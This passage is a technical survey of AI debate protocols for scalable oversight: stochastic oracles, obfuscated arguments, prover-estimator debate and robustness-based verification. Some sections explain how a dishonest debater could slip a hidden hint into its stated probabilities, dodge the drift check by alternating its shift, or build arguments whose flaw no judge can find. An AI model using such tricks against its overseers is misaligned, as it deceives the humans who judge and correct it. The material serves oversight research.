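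The proof assumes that the judge knows which earlier places a step reads. For parity these places are obvious, but for other machines a dishonest Bob could name the wrong ones. A standard construction prevents this by making the machine access its memory in a fixed order, which adds another factor of about log T.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues classify the protocol as debate with cross-examination because the judge reads only selected parts of the trace and can ask a separate copy of Alice for any bit of it. With language models, creating that copy only requires running the model again without the earlier messages.

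### When the oracle answers at random

Both protocols require O to give the same answer each time it gets the same query. Otherwise, as Irving and colleagues point out, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step is plausible but the result is extremely unlikely. She might claim that a fair coin came up heads a hundred times in a row. Each toss could have come up heads, so Bob can't name a wrong step. The debaters could fix all the random outcomes in advance as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to play such a debate.

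Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice state probabilities instead. For each bit of the trace:

1. Alice states the probability that the bit is 1, given the trace so far.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. The bit is 1 if the result is no greater than Alice's probability, and 0 otherwise.
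4. Bob may object to the probability. The judge then samples the step many times, which for a query means asking O the same question repeatedly, and decides for Alice if her probability is close to the observed frequency.

If Bob never objects, the last bit of the trace decides the debate. Neither debater can control the coin tosses, because the sum is uniformly random if at least one of the two numbers is. The separate copies ensure that nobody sees one number before choosing the other.

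The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice follows a written plan, and one step is to exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Suppose she excludes a study and says that a person would find a clear flaw in it with probability 3/4. If Bob objects, human raters assess only that study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them find a clear flaw.

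Sampling can't reveal very small errors in a probability, and small errors at many steps can add up. The theorem therefore requires M to be stable. M is K-Lipschitz if changing all of O's probabilities by at most δ changes the probability that M answers "yes" by at most Kδ. How large K is depends heavily on the computation:

- For the parity of 1,000 answers, K can be as high as 1,000. If an oracle that never errs starts giving the wrong answer 0.1% of the time, the parity comes out right only 57% of the time.
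- For a majority vote among 1,000 answers, each "yes" with probability 90%, K is below 2.5, because the probabilities would have to fall by about 40 points to change the result.
- If M approves a contract only when a rater approves each of its 1,000 passages, K is again about 1,000. When the chance of approval falls from 100% to 99.9% for each passage, it falls to 37% for the contract.

The contract is uncomfortably close to the paper's motivating example, a long legal document in which every passage must be correct. Asking about each passage three times and taking the majority answer would reduce K to about 35, if the three answers are independent.

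The debaters do K² times as much work, K²T log T in total, because they have to estimate the probability at each step by sampling. The judge makes on the order of K² queries. Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if her claim is true and at most 2/5 if it is false, and repeating the debate widens this gap. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the judge saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of T, a condition that rules out parity and the simple version of the contract.

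Even when K is constant, the number of queries can be very large. With the constants in the proof, the judge checks Alice's probability to within 1/(600K), which takes nearly 20 million queries for K = 1. The authors also verified a version of the theorem with different constants in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Whatever the constants, any protocol that tests a probability by sampling needs many samples to detect a small error.

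### What honest play leaves open

Since the judge can't detect small errors, Alice has some freedom in the probabilities she states. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies how she could use it. Suppose the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Alice also wants to hint at whether neglected maintenance caused the damage, a question nobody has asked. She estimates every probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if neglect was the cause and subtracts Δ if it was not.

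For Δ below 1/(2400K), the hint provably hardly affects the debate. Against an honest Bob who samples enough, Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that M answers "yes". As Δ gets larger, Bob becomes increasingly likely to object and win.

The trace carries information about the hidden fact, and the amount grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the trace reveals a substantial part of that fact. (The paper's discussion gives a faster rate, ΔT, which the theorem doesn't support.) With K = 1 and Δ near the limit, Δ²T reaches 1 after roughly six million steps. An objection from Bob can reveal the hidden fact immediately. If Alice estimates a probability from R samples, her honest figure is a multiple of 1/R, so her stated figure usually shows whether she added or subtracted Δ.

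Besides the stability of M, the result about hidden information assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99% and that the hidden fact is uncertain beforehand. Most steps of an ordinary machine involve no chance, and Holland and colleagues suggest leaving such steps out of the analysis, so only the uncertain steps count toward the six million. The theorem also measures the information in the trace, which a human judge might never notice.

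As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's probabilities have drifted in one direction over the last W steps. An honest Alice still wins a true claim with probability at least 3/5, while an Alice who shifts her probabilities by at least 1/(150K√W) wins with probability at most 1/150. For K = 1, catching a shift of 1/2400 takes a window of 256 steps. If Bob objects, the judge has to sample every step in the window, which takes about 11 billion samples with the paper's constants. Alice could evade the check by reversing the direction of her shift at every other step, because the errors would cancel out but someone who knew the pattern could still read the hint. Holland and colleagues claim only to limit the strategy they studied.

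None of this makes the verdict wrong. The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee that an honest debater can win, but not that every winning debater behaves the same way. With a deterministic oracle, debaters lose this particular freedom because M has only one correct trace on a given input.

### What the honest debater has to be able to do

The theorems express the honest debater's work in terms of T, so they are useful only if M exists and T is manageable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a key limitation. The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that people could check one by one, given enough time.

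An AI system might not reason in steps that a person can check. Suppose Alice solves a problem in a thousand steps of her own, each of which would take a million human-checkable steps to justify. She then has to write a trace of a billion steps, a million times as many as she needed to find the answer. Some computations might have no human-checkable trace of polynomial length, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate could handle these efficiently.

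The protocols also extend to problems for which nobody has supplied a method. Alice first writes down a solution, such as a plan for the caffeine review with a justification of each step, and M is then the procedure for checking it. The debate takes about as much work as before, not counting the work of finding the solution, which the theorem assumes Alice already has.

Alice and Bob also need to know how O would answer. In the formal model they can query it freely, but in training only the judge's queries go to real people, and the debaters have to predict what people would say. Training can therefore take little human time even when T is large, but the debaters' predictions have to be extremely accurate.

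Suppose Alice gives one false answer in a parity trace with a billion oracle answers, and Bob predicts each answer correctly with probability 99.9999%. He will disagree with her in about a thousand places, and he will be wrong in all but one of them. He can name only one step, so his chance of picking her false answer is about one in a thousand. An honest Alice with the same accuracy would have about a thousand errors in her trace, and Bob could win by naming any of them, even if her parity happened to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debaters could manage with an approximately correct oracle, but their theorems don't cover this case.

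Finally, Bob has to be able to redo Alice's work. This is a reasonable requirement if the debaters are copies of the same model and the steps are explicit, because finding the error takes him no longer than running M. His ability matters even more after training, because nobody else would then be checking Alice's output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose to continue the debates at that stage without human judges, and to trust her output unless Bob points out a flaw.

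### The cost compared with a single prover

Goldreich's *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* surveys two main ways to build an efficient proof with a single prover. One is GKR, which works best for computations that a shallow circuit can carry out. The other, from *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016), is for polynomial-time computations that use limited memory. The table compares them with the two debates for deterministic oracles, ignoring constant factors, where n is the length of the input.

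| | Midpoint debate | Trace debate | GKR | Constant-round proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prover's work | T log T for each debater | T log T for each debater | Polynomial in the circuit's size | Polynomial in n |
| Verifier's work | S log T | l log T | n times a polynomial in the circuit's depth and the logarithm of its size | S² times a power of log T |
| Verifier's oracle questions | At most 1 | At most 1 | Computation can't use an arbitrary oracle | Computation can't use an arbitrary oracle |
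| Needs a truthful opponent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Works with every oracle | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The figure for the verifier in the constant-round proof comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. In 2023 they described it as an open question whether a single-prover proof could reduce S² to S. The midpoint debate already does this with a much simpler protocol, but it needs a second party who can run the whole computation. The constant-round proof relies on the PCP theorem, so like GKR it fails when the computation uses an arbitrary oracle.

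Both kinds of protocol protect the verifier from a liar with unlimited computing power. In a debate, Bob provides this protection, and he has to do about T steps of work to find one error. In GKR, the verifier's random challenges expose a false claim without showing where the error is, so an algebraic proof doesn't need a capable opponent. If Bob can't evaluate the steps himself in a debate, he may know that Alice's conclusion is false but be unable to identify a wrong step.

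## How can a flaw stay hidden in a debate, and what has been proposed against it?

An algebraic proof spreads a single error over almost every point of a large field, so a random check can expose it. In a trace, the error stays in one place, and someone has to know where it is to point it out.

In the debates so far, Bob could find the wrong step by running the computation himself. For some false arguments, he has no practical way to find the wrong step.

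### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested the format proposed by Irving and colleagues by having people debate physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which few of the many steps are wrong. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false.

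To build an argument with a hidden flaw, Alice picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer. She then defends both claims in the same way.

Barnes and Christiano give an example from formal logic. Suppose everyone knows that a statement F is false, and Alice wants to argue for it. She picks a statement A that neither debater can decide, and makes two claims:

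- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F, and exactly one of them is false, but Bob can only guess which. If A is false, the first is false. Otherwise the second is false, because it leads from a true statement to a false one.

Alice then picks another undecided statement, B, and replaces the claim that A is true with two more: "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A is true". If A is true, both are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. She splits the claim about F in the same way. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and as far as Bob can tell, it could be any of them.

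The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because an honest argument may also have many steps that must all be correct. A dishonest Bob can claim that such an argument contains an error he can't find. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a long argument in which every step that anyone checks is almost certain to be correct. If Bob must name an error to win, obfuscated arguments succeed, but if he can win without naming one, he can defeat honest arguments.

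Debaters can disagree very little about any single step. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments that each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. On claims that a judge could assess, the debaters' probabilities were at most about as far apart as 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to decide for the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

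As far as they could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), still lists as an open question whether such arguments emerge in practice as predicted.

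### A number with two secret factors

In a standard example from cryptography, someone multiplies two random 309-digit primes to get x and keeps the primes secret. The debate is about whether x is prime.

Both debaters can quickly find out that x isn't prime. If it were, dividing 2ˣ⁻¹ by x would leave a remainder of 1. For example, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 can't be prime, and this calculation doesn't use its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which computers use for large numbers, refines this idea. Finding the factors of x is much harder, and the RSA cryptosystem is secure only if nobody can do it.

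Alice nevertheless claims that x is prime. She splits the numbers between 1 and x into 1,000 intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor of x. Only the two secret primes divide x, so at most two of her 1,000 claims are false. If Bob challenges one claim at random, he has at most a 0.2% chance of picking a false one.

If the intervals all had the same width, Bob would know that both factors lie in the first one, because they have only half as many digits as x. Alice therefore makes the intervals narrower where the factors are likely to be, so that no interval is obviously the one containing a factor. If Bob could still reliably identify the false claim, he could do the same with smaller and smaller intervals until he had factored x.

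When Bob challenges an interval, Alice divides it into 1,000 smaller ones. After three rounds, Bob could have reached any of a billion intervals, of which at most two contain a factor. Random challenges therefore lead him to a false claim with probability at most two in a billion.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to cause trouble, since a judge could learn that searching for factors is a suspicious way to show that a number is prime. They were more worried about the physics arguments, where they found no such warning sign.

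### Why delegation saves no work

Even an honest Alice has a reason to argue in large steps. The trace debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires her to write out every step in a form people can check, which may take far longer than solving the problem. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) models this situation with two oracles. H gives human judgements, and D gives the answers that the AI debaters can produce with their own methods. Each oracle can answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". D can answer every question that H can, and more, but people could in principle check any of D's answers by breaking it down into many questions for H.

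Suppose Alice solves a problem by asking D 1,000 questions, and justifying each answer takes 1,000 human-checkable steps. A full trace would have a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice first writes down only D's 1,000 answers. Bob disputes one, Alice writes out the 1,000 steps behind it, and Bob picks one of those for the judge to check. Alice has then written 2,000 steps. If we replace 1,000 with t, she writes 2t steps instead of t², and with k levels of delegation she writes kt instead of tᵏ.

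This works only if Bob knows which of D's answers to dispute. Suppose D's true answer to all 1,000 questions is "unknown". Alice can still write "yes" or "no" for each, so that exactly one is wrong and neither debater knows which. To find it, Bob may have to go through the human-checkable steps behind every answer. There are a million of these steps, so delegation would no longer save any work.

The problem therefore comes from steps that neither debater can feasibly check. If Alice must write out the full trace of an agreed procedure and Bob can rerun it, he will find the first wrong step, however well she hides it. She gains an advantage when the full trace is too long to write out and she can choose how to summarize it. The human oracle isn't the cause, since the factoring example doesn't use one. The question isn't too hard either, because a short trace of the Miller–Rabin test would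 show that x isn't prime, but Alice avoids that trace by choosing a different argument.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that with polynomial-time debaters, people can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the verifier may toss coins while checking the proof. They had hoped debate would reach PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination. An expert may know an answer through concepts that took years to learn, while the argument a layperson could follow is structured differently and is too long for the expert to search for errors.

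### Sum-check on the same claim

If no oracle were involved, a verifier could use algebra to expose Alice's lie about x without finding a factor. The procedure for testing whether a number divides x is known, so the verifier can write the test as a polynomial, with variables for the number's digits and the intermediate results. It can then use sum-check to verify how many numbers between 1 and x divide x. Alice claims there are none, but there are two.

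Like any lying prover in sum-check, she has only a small chance of passing the last check. Even with a hundred million variables, each of degree at most ten, and a field of prime size 2¹²⁷ − 1, that chance is below one in 10²⁹.

But suppose x really is prime, and an honest prover uses this protocol to confirm that x has no factors. The prover's first claim is easy, since the count is zero. After the first random challenge, it has to add up the polynomial's values at points that are no longer bit strings, and the count doesn't determine those values. The sum has more than 10⁶⁰⁰ terms, and in general nobody knows a shortcut. The honest prover may therefore need exponential time to defend a true claim, whereas in the debate the honest Bob needed exponential time to refute a false one.

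An honest prover could instead use GKR to prove the result of a fast primality test. This avoids the exponential sum, but it works because the test runs in polynomial time and has a manageable trace, so a trace debate can handle it too. Algebra removes the need for Bob to find the error, but it doesn't give the honest prover a feasible way to justify every true claim. If the claims also depend on human judgement, sum-check fails at the final evaluation, as it does with any arbitrary oracle.

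### Questions with planted answers

Another approach is to test whether Alice could know the answers she claims to know. In the factoring example, Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest that Bob choose two primes, multiply them to get a new number, y, and give y to a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate about x. If the copy claims that no interval contains a factor of y, Bob names one of his primes and the judge checks that it divides y. If the copy says it doesn't know, this suggests that Alice didn't know the answers for x either.

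Bob's two primes are a trapdoor, a secret that makes a hard question easy for him. For the method to work in general, he must be able to produce questions together with their answers, and Alice must be unable to tell these questions from real ones. If Bob's primes were slightly longer than the prime factors of x, a dishonest copy could recognize the planted number and answer "unknown" only for that number.

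Some questions don't allow such planting. One example uses a cryptographic hash function h that turns 2n bits into n bits. Given a random string x of n bits, the question is whether some string w makes h(x, w) equal to a fixed value, such as all zeros. To plant an answer, Bob would have to find a matching x and w, and even one such pair is infeasible to find if the hash function is good.

A small change to the question makes planting easy. Suppose the question specifies both x and a target y, and asks whether some w makes h(x, w) equal to y. Bob can choose x and w at random and compute y. Without w, nobody can feasibly tell his pair of x and y from a random one. Planting seems to be easier here because Bob can now adjust the question to fit an answer he has already chosen.

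Brown-Cohen and Irving considered guaranteeing this freedom by restricting which questions come up. Whenever the debaters might face the question of whether some w passes a test, they would have to be about as likely to face the question of whether some w fails it. Bob could then choose w first and ask whichever question it answers. However, this condition is unreasonable because it would force the debaters to face intractable questions. For example, it is easy to find out whether there is a route of at most 100 kilometres between two towns, but it can be extremely hard to find out whether there is a longer one that never visits the same place twice.

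They left open which problems have suitable trapdoors. The approach can treat human judgement as a black box, but Bob needs to know a lot about the questions. If the answer depends on human judgement, he has to invent realistic questions for which he knows what people would say and Alice doesn't.

### Probabilities instead of accusations

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes who has to find the error. Bob becomes an estimator, who only says how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. The debate starts with Alice's answer to the question and Bob's probability that the answer is "yes". Alice gets a small reward if her answer matches a random draw made with Bob's probability. Each round then goes as follows:

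1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim down into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from these probabilities determines whether the current claim comes out true. Alice gains points if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
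5. Alice chooses a subclaim for the next round.

After the last round, the judge queries O about the remaining claim and compares the answer with Bob's probability for it.

We can apply this to the factoring example, with ten intervals per round. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so Alice needs to cover only that range, and exactly one of her ten claims is false. Bob says that x has a 0% chance of being prime, that each interval has a 90% chance of containing no factor, and that exactly one of them contains a factor. These probabilities are consistent. If he had treated the ten claims as independent, the chance of all ten being true would have been 35%, and Alice could have exploited the contradiction with his 0%.

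Alice picks an interval and divides it into ten. Bob now gives each new claim a 99% chance of being true, and in the next round 99.9%. When the judge checks one of these claims, Alice can bet that Bob's probability was too low. She wins a tiny amount nearly every time, but loses almost a full point in the rare case that she has hit a factor. On average she breaks even, and she never receives the opening reward, because Bob gave "prime" a probability of 0%.

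Bob's probabilities only have to be good enough that Alice can't find a systematic error in them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that such a Bob exists by starting from an estimator that assigns every combination the same probability. Whenever Alice could compute a test that distinguishes the estimates from the truth, the proof adjusts them in the direction the test indicates. After a limited number of these corrections, no such test has an advantage above a chosen threshold. The finished Bob consists of the corrections and calls to Alice's strategy, so he needs only moderately more computing power than she does.

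Nobody could carry out this procedure in practice, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him. His size also grows as 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims and impractically large for 1,000, so Alice has to split her claims into a few subclaims at a time.

### The price is stability

A dishonest Bob can use the same probabilities against a true claim. Suppose x is prime and Alice's ten interval claims are all true. Bob can still say that x has a 0% chance of being prime, and that exactly one of the ten claims is false but he doesn't know which, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice knows that 90% is too low, but it is off by only ten percentage points, while his error about the conclusion was a hundred. Each further round makes the error ten times smaller.

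The protocol therefore works only for arguments in which small errors in the subclaims can't cause a large error in the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, however the errors are related. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

| How the conclusion depends on the subclaims | ρ |
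|---|---|
| All 10 claims must be true, and they are | 10 |
| A majority of 99 studies must support it, and 66 do | About 3.9 |
| A majority of 99 studies must support it, and 50 do | 50 |
| It is the parity of 99 answers | 99 |

In the second row, at least 17 of the 66 supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If 17 chosen at random are wrong, each supporting study has a 17/66 probability of being wrong, and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. In the third row, one wrong study is enough to change the conclusion.

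The number of points at stake grows by a factor of ρ in each round, so an honest Alice who always names Bob's largest error can recover more than he gained by lying in earlier rounds. In a debate with d rounds, her average reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if she can answer every subclaim in her own argument. If she answers only 90% of questions correctly, a suitable Bob can limit her average to 90% of that amount plus a small error η. This limit holds even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can solve the subclaims.

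The difference in reward can be very small. For ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest Alice is guaranteed 1/4096 of a point per debate, so distinguishing her from an Alice who is wrong 10% of the time requires an η well below a tenth of that. The bound on Bob's size grows with 1/η², or roughly with ρ²ᵈ. Writing out the complete argument would take about qᵈ claims, so for deep arguments the theorem guarantees a saving only if ρ is less than the square root of q.

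The first version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, and its main theorem contained an error. The July 2026 version corrects the error by using the separate probability of each subclaim, as in the definition above.

The theorem needs stability only to ensure that an honest Alice can win. If her best argument is unstable, she may lose although she is right, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument. UK AISI describes the protocol as safe for all questions but useful only for stable ones. In its safety case, UK AISI leaves blank the evidence that real questions are stable. Mathematical proofs are an obvious difficulty because one wrong step can invalidate the result. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use probabilities for the rest.

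UK AISI also points out that Alice could use the same term with different meanings in different subclaims. Cross-examination punishes this inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

The protocol works with every oracle O, since it uses O only to answer questions about the last claim. But the guarantee against a dishonest Alice is an average over many questions, so she may still win on some of them. The guarantee also assumes that Bob has adapted to one particular Alice. In training, Bob would need several updates for each update to Alice to catch up with her latest strategy.

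### Choosing a claim by its weight

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), removes the last two limitations with a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob either shows that the conclusion depends too delicately on these answers, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. At the end, the judge queries O about the one remaining claim.

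Suppose a conclusion needs the support of a majority of 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 support it. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 statements must be lies. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, without reading any papers, he has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 26%, of picking a lie. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, there may be just one lie among her statements. Bob then objects that the argument is too sensitive.

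Sometimes Bob should check certain subclaims more often than others. Suppose the conclusion also requires that a particular dataset is genuine. If he chose among this claim and the 66 papers with equal probability, he would check the dataset in only one of 67 debates on average. Instead, he gives each subclaim a weight and picks it with a probability proportional to that weight. He makes the total of all the weights as small as possible, but any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. In this example, the dataset gets a weight of 1 and each paper a weight of 1/17, which adds up to about 4.9, so Bob checks the dataset about 20% of the time.

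The smallest possible total is the fractional block sensitivity, which equals the ρ of the stability condition. If it exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses. If it doesn't and her conclusion is false, correcting all her false subclaims would change the conclusion, so these subclaims have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. For simple rules such as a majority, he can write down the weights directly. For an arbitrary rule, the number of sets he has to consider can grow as fast as 2ᑫ.

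Over d rounds, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. A three-level argument with 99 subclaims at each step has 970,299 claims at the lowest level. With ρ = 66/17, Bob's chance of catching a false claim in one debate is at least about 1 in 59. Running about 270 debates, with one human judgement in each, would raise this to 99%.

This guarantee holds for every individual question, and Bob can use the same strategy against any Alice. An honest Alice always wins if she has an argument within the sensitivity limit and can answer every subclaim in it. Whether or not x is prime, the protocol rejects the argument with 1,000 intervals unless the limit is at least 1,000. Alice can stay within the limit by nesting small groups of intervals, but this adds rounds, and Bob's chance of reaching a factor is still about one in the number of intervals. For a prime x, an honest Alice would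 do better to present a fast primality test.

### A limit for black-box judgements

Li and colleagues also show that no protocol can do substantially better if it can access people's judgements only through queries. They consider an argument with d levels in which every step has sensitivity at least ρ and every lowest-level claim requires a different query. They treat Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees the whole argument. This checker needs at least ρᵈ/3 queries to be right with probability 2/3 whatever O's answers are.

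The proof extends the flipping argument. There is always a set of lowest-level claims that the checker is unlikely to query but whose reversal would change the conclusion. Flipping O's answers on that set makes a true conclusion false, and the checker usually doesn't notice.

For the parity of N answers, splitting the list into halves gives ρ = 2 at each of log₂ N levels, so ρᵈ = N and the checker needs at least N/3 queries. The flipping argument gave the same bound for a verifier with a single prover. In a parity debate, the judge makes only one query, but Bob makes about N, and the bound applies to their combined total. Debate can therefore save human effort on a sensitive computation, but a debater still has to do the search.

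The bound implies that the protocol is optimal for each argument, up to the extra repetitions needed for near certainty. A better protocol would have to use something other than queries. Li and colleagues mention that it could exploit Alice's computational limits, which is also the idea behind planted questions. The proof of IP = PSPACE shows how much a verifier can gain from knowing how a computation works, but Li and colleagues consider it implausible to do the same with human judgement, because someone would essentially have to read the code of human judgement.

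Unlike in a parity debate, Bob never has to know which subclaim is false in this protocol. He computes weights from the structure of the argument and makes a random choice. A judge who can toss coins and compute the weights could do this without him, leaving Alice as a single prover. For parity, this judge would again need about N attempts to catch a single false answer, but far fewer are enough for an argument that tolerates many errors.

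## When can a single prover be checked despite the oracle?

A verifier can check a single prover despite the oracle if it can also query the oracle's low-degree extension, or if a few wrong oracle answers wouldn't change the result of the computation. One wrong answer flips a parity, but parity is easy to check with the low-degree extension.

### Giving the verifier the extension

Aaronson and Wigderson defined algebrization in 2008 to describe what algebraic proofs can do with an oracle. The inclusion PSPACE ⊆ IP algebrizes if, for every oracle A and every low-degree extension Ã of A, every problem that a PSPACE machine can decide with A has an interactive proof whose verifier can query Ã.

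Aaronson and Wigderson proved that the statement does algebrize. The protocol is the usual algebraic one, except that the verifier queries Ã for the values of the oracle gates in the last check. In the parity example, this gives the verifier the one number it lacked, the extension's value at (17, 5, 40).

The definition gives the extension to the verifier but not to the PSPACE machine. If the machine could also query Ã, the formula would contain gates for Ã, and the last check would require an extension of Ã, then an extension of that, and so on. Fortnow had earlier built oracles that contain this infinite series of extensions and showed that IP = PSPACE relative to them. Aaronson and Wigderson avoided such oracles because it seems extremely difficult to prove that two classes differ relative to them, and they wanted to prove such differences to show the limits of algebraic methods. They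 found that no algebrizing proof can settle P versus NP. *Affine Relativization* later reformulated the notion, and *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds* (2025) adds more statements that such proofs can't establish.

If the extension has degree 1 in each variable, the verifier can find the parity without a prover by querying the extension at the point where every coordinate is 1/2. Aaronson and Wigderson credit this observation to Juma, Kabanets, Rackoff and Shpilka. In the field of 101 elements, 1/2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which is 1 in this field. At (51, 51, 51), all eight strings have weight 1/8, so the extension's value is one eighth of the number of "yes" answers. For the answers 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the value is 89, and 8 × 89 = 712, which is 5 in this field.

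This shortcut fails if the extension may have degree 2. Adding x₁(1 − x₁) doesn't change the extension's values on bit strings, but the value at (51, 51, 51) becomes 64, and 8 × 64 gives a count of 7. Sum-check still works with this extension, because the sum involves only the values on bit strings.

Someone has to supply the oracle's polynomial extension. If the oracle has no structure, they must know all its answers to do so, and the verifier must trust the result. The operator of a database could supply the extension, but a person who can judge any page of a contract can't say what value a polynomial extending those judgements would take at a point such as (17, 5, 40).

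### Computations that survive a few wrong answers

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen et al., ICML 2026) also studies oracles without an extension. It calls a computation ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output.

Suppose a computation takes a majority vote over 1,000 oracle answers, of which 600 are "yes". Changing 5% of them leaves at least 550 "yes" answers, so the result is the same. It takes at least 100 changes to produce a tie. If the computation took the parity of the answers instead, changing a single answer would change the result.

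The definition is stricter when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose the first answer determines which of two lists of questions the computation asks next. If we change that answer, all the later questions change, and O answers the new ones correctly. Chen and colleagues count this as one altered answer, so a robust computation must reach the same result with either list.

### Commit and sample

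For robust computations, a verifier can check a few of the oracle's answers at random. The simplest protocol of Chen and colleagues goes as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every question to O with its answer.
2. The prover hashes each entry in the record, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. It sends this hash to the verifier as a fingerprint of the record.
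3. The prover proves that it knows a record with this fingerprint, and that the computation asks the recorded questions and gives the claimed output if it receives the recorded answers.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, along with the hashes that link them to the fingerprint, and the verifier queries O to check each answer.

Step 3 doesn't use the oracle, because the record contains all the answers. The prover can therefore use a standard succinct argument, which Joe Kilian developed in 1992.

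If the claimed output is false, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are wrong. For ε = 5%, the probability that 40 checks all miss the wrong answers is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13. With 180 checks, this bound falls to about one in 10,000, regardless of the record's length. In the vote with 600 "yes" answers, a fraudulent record must contain at least 100 wrong answers, so 40 checks miss them all less than 1.5% of the time. But the verifier can't rely on this lower figure if the split is unknown.

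For parity, a fraudulent record needs only one wrong answer, so the protocol saves nothing.

The prover must send the fingerprint before it learns which entries the verifier will check. Otherwise it could claim a false majority and then answer every check truthfully. The fingerprint fixes the record because the hash function is collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A prover with enough computing power could find such inputs, so the guarantee covers only efficient provers.

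### Checking a robust computation without cryptography

Chen and colleagues also give protocols that work against provers with unlimited computing power. These use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few positions of a long string. The verifier will probably reject unless the string is close to one that has the claimed property. Here, the string is the record of questions and answers, and the property is that the record leads to the claimed output.

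If no oracle query depends on an earlier answer, the input determines all the queries and O determines all the answers, so there is only one true record, which the prover can't change. The verifier asks the prover for the entries it wants to read, queries O to check the answers, and uses GKR to check that the computation makes those queries. GKR works here because determining the queries doesn't involve the oracle. Entries that pass both checks belong to the true record. If the claimed output is false, the true record is far from every record that leads to that output, so the verifier will probably reject.

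GKR can't check questions that depend on the oracle's earlier answers. For example, a literature review might first ask the oracle which of 1,000 abstracts are relevant, then ask it about the relevant papers.

Another proof of proximity, showing that the second-stage questions follow from the first-stage record, would not solve this problem, because it guarantees only that they follow from some record close to the true one. Even if the review's conclusion is robust to small changes in the record, its list of relevant papers isn't, since changing one answer adds or removes a paper. The prover could therefore wait to see which entries the verifier requests, then choose whichever slightly altered record suits it.

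Chen and colleagues prevent this by having the prover send a checksum of each stage's record at the start. To make a simple checksum of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, we number them from 1 to 1,000 in binary, which takes ten digits. The checksum has one bit for each digit position, and that bit is 1 if an odd number of the "yes" answers are numbered with a 1 in that position. If two different records each differ from the true one in at most one answer, they differ from each other in at most two. Their checksums therefore differ, because two different numbers have different digits in at least one position.

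The checksum's length grows roughly in proportion to the number of altered answers it allows for. At most one record close to the true one matches the checksum, so even a prover with unlimited computing power has to use that record for the rest of the protocol.

### One question to a low-degree oracle

Chen and colleagues' last protocol requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial that the verifier can query at any field element. With such an oracle, the verifier needs only one query, and the computation doesn't have to be robust.

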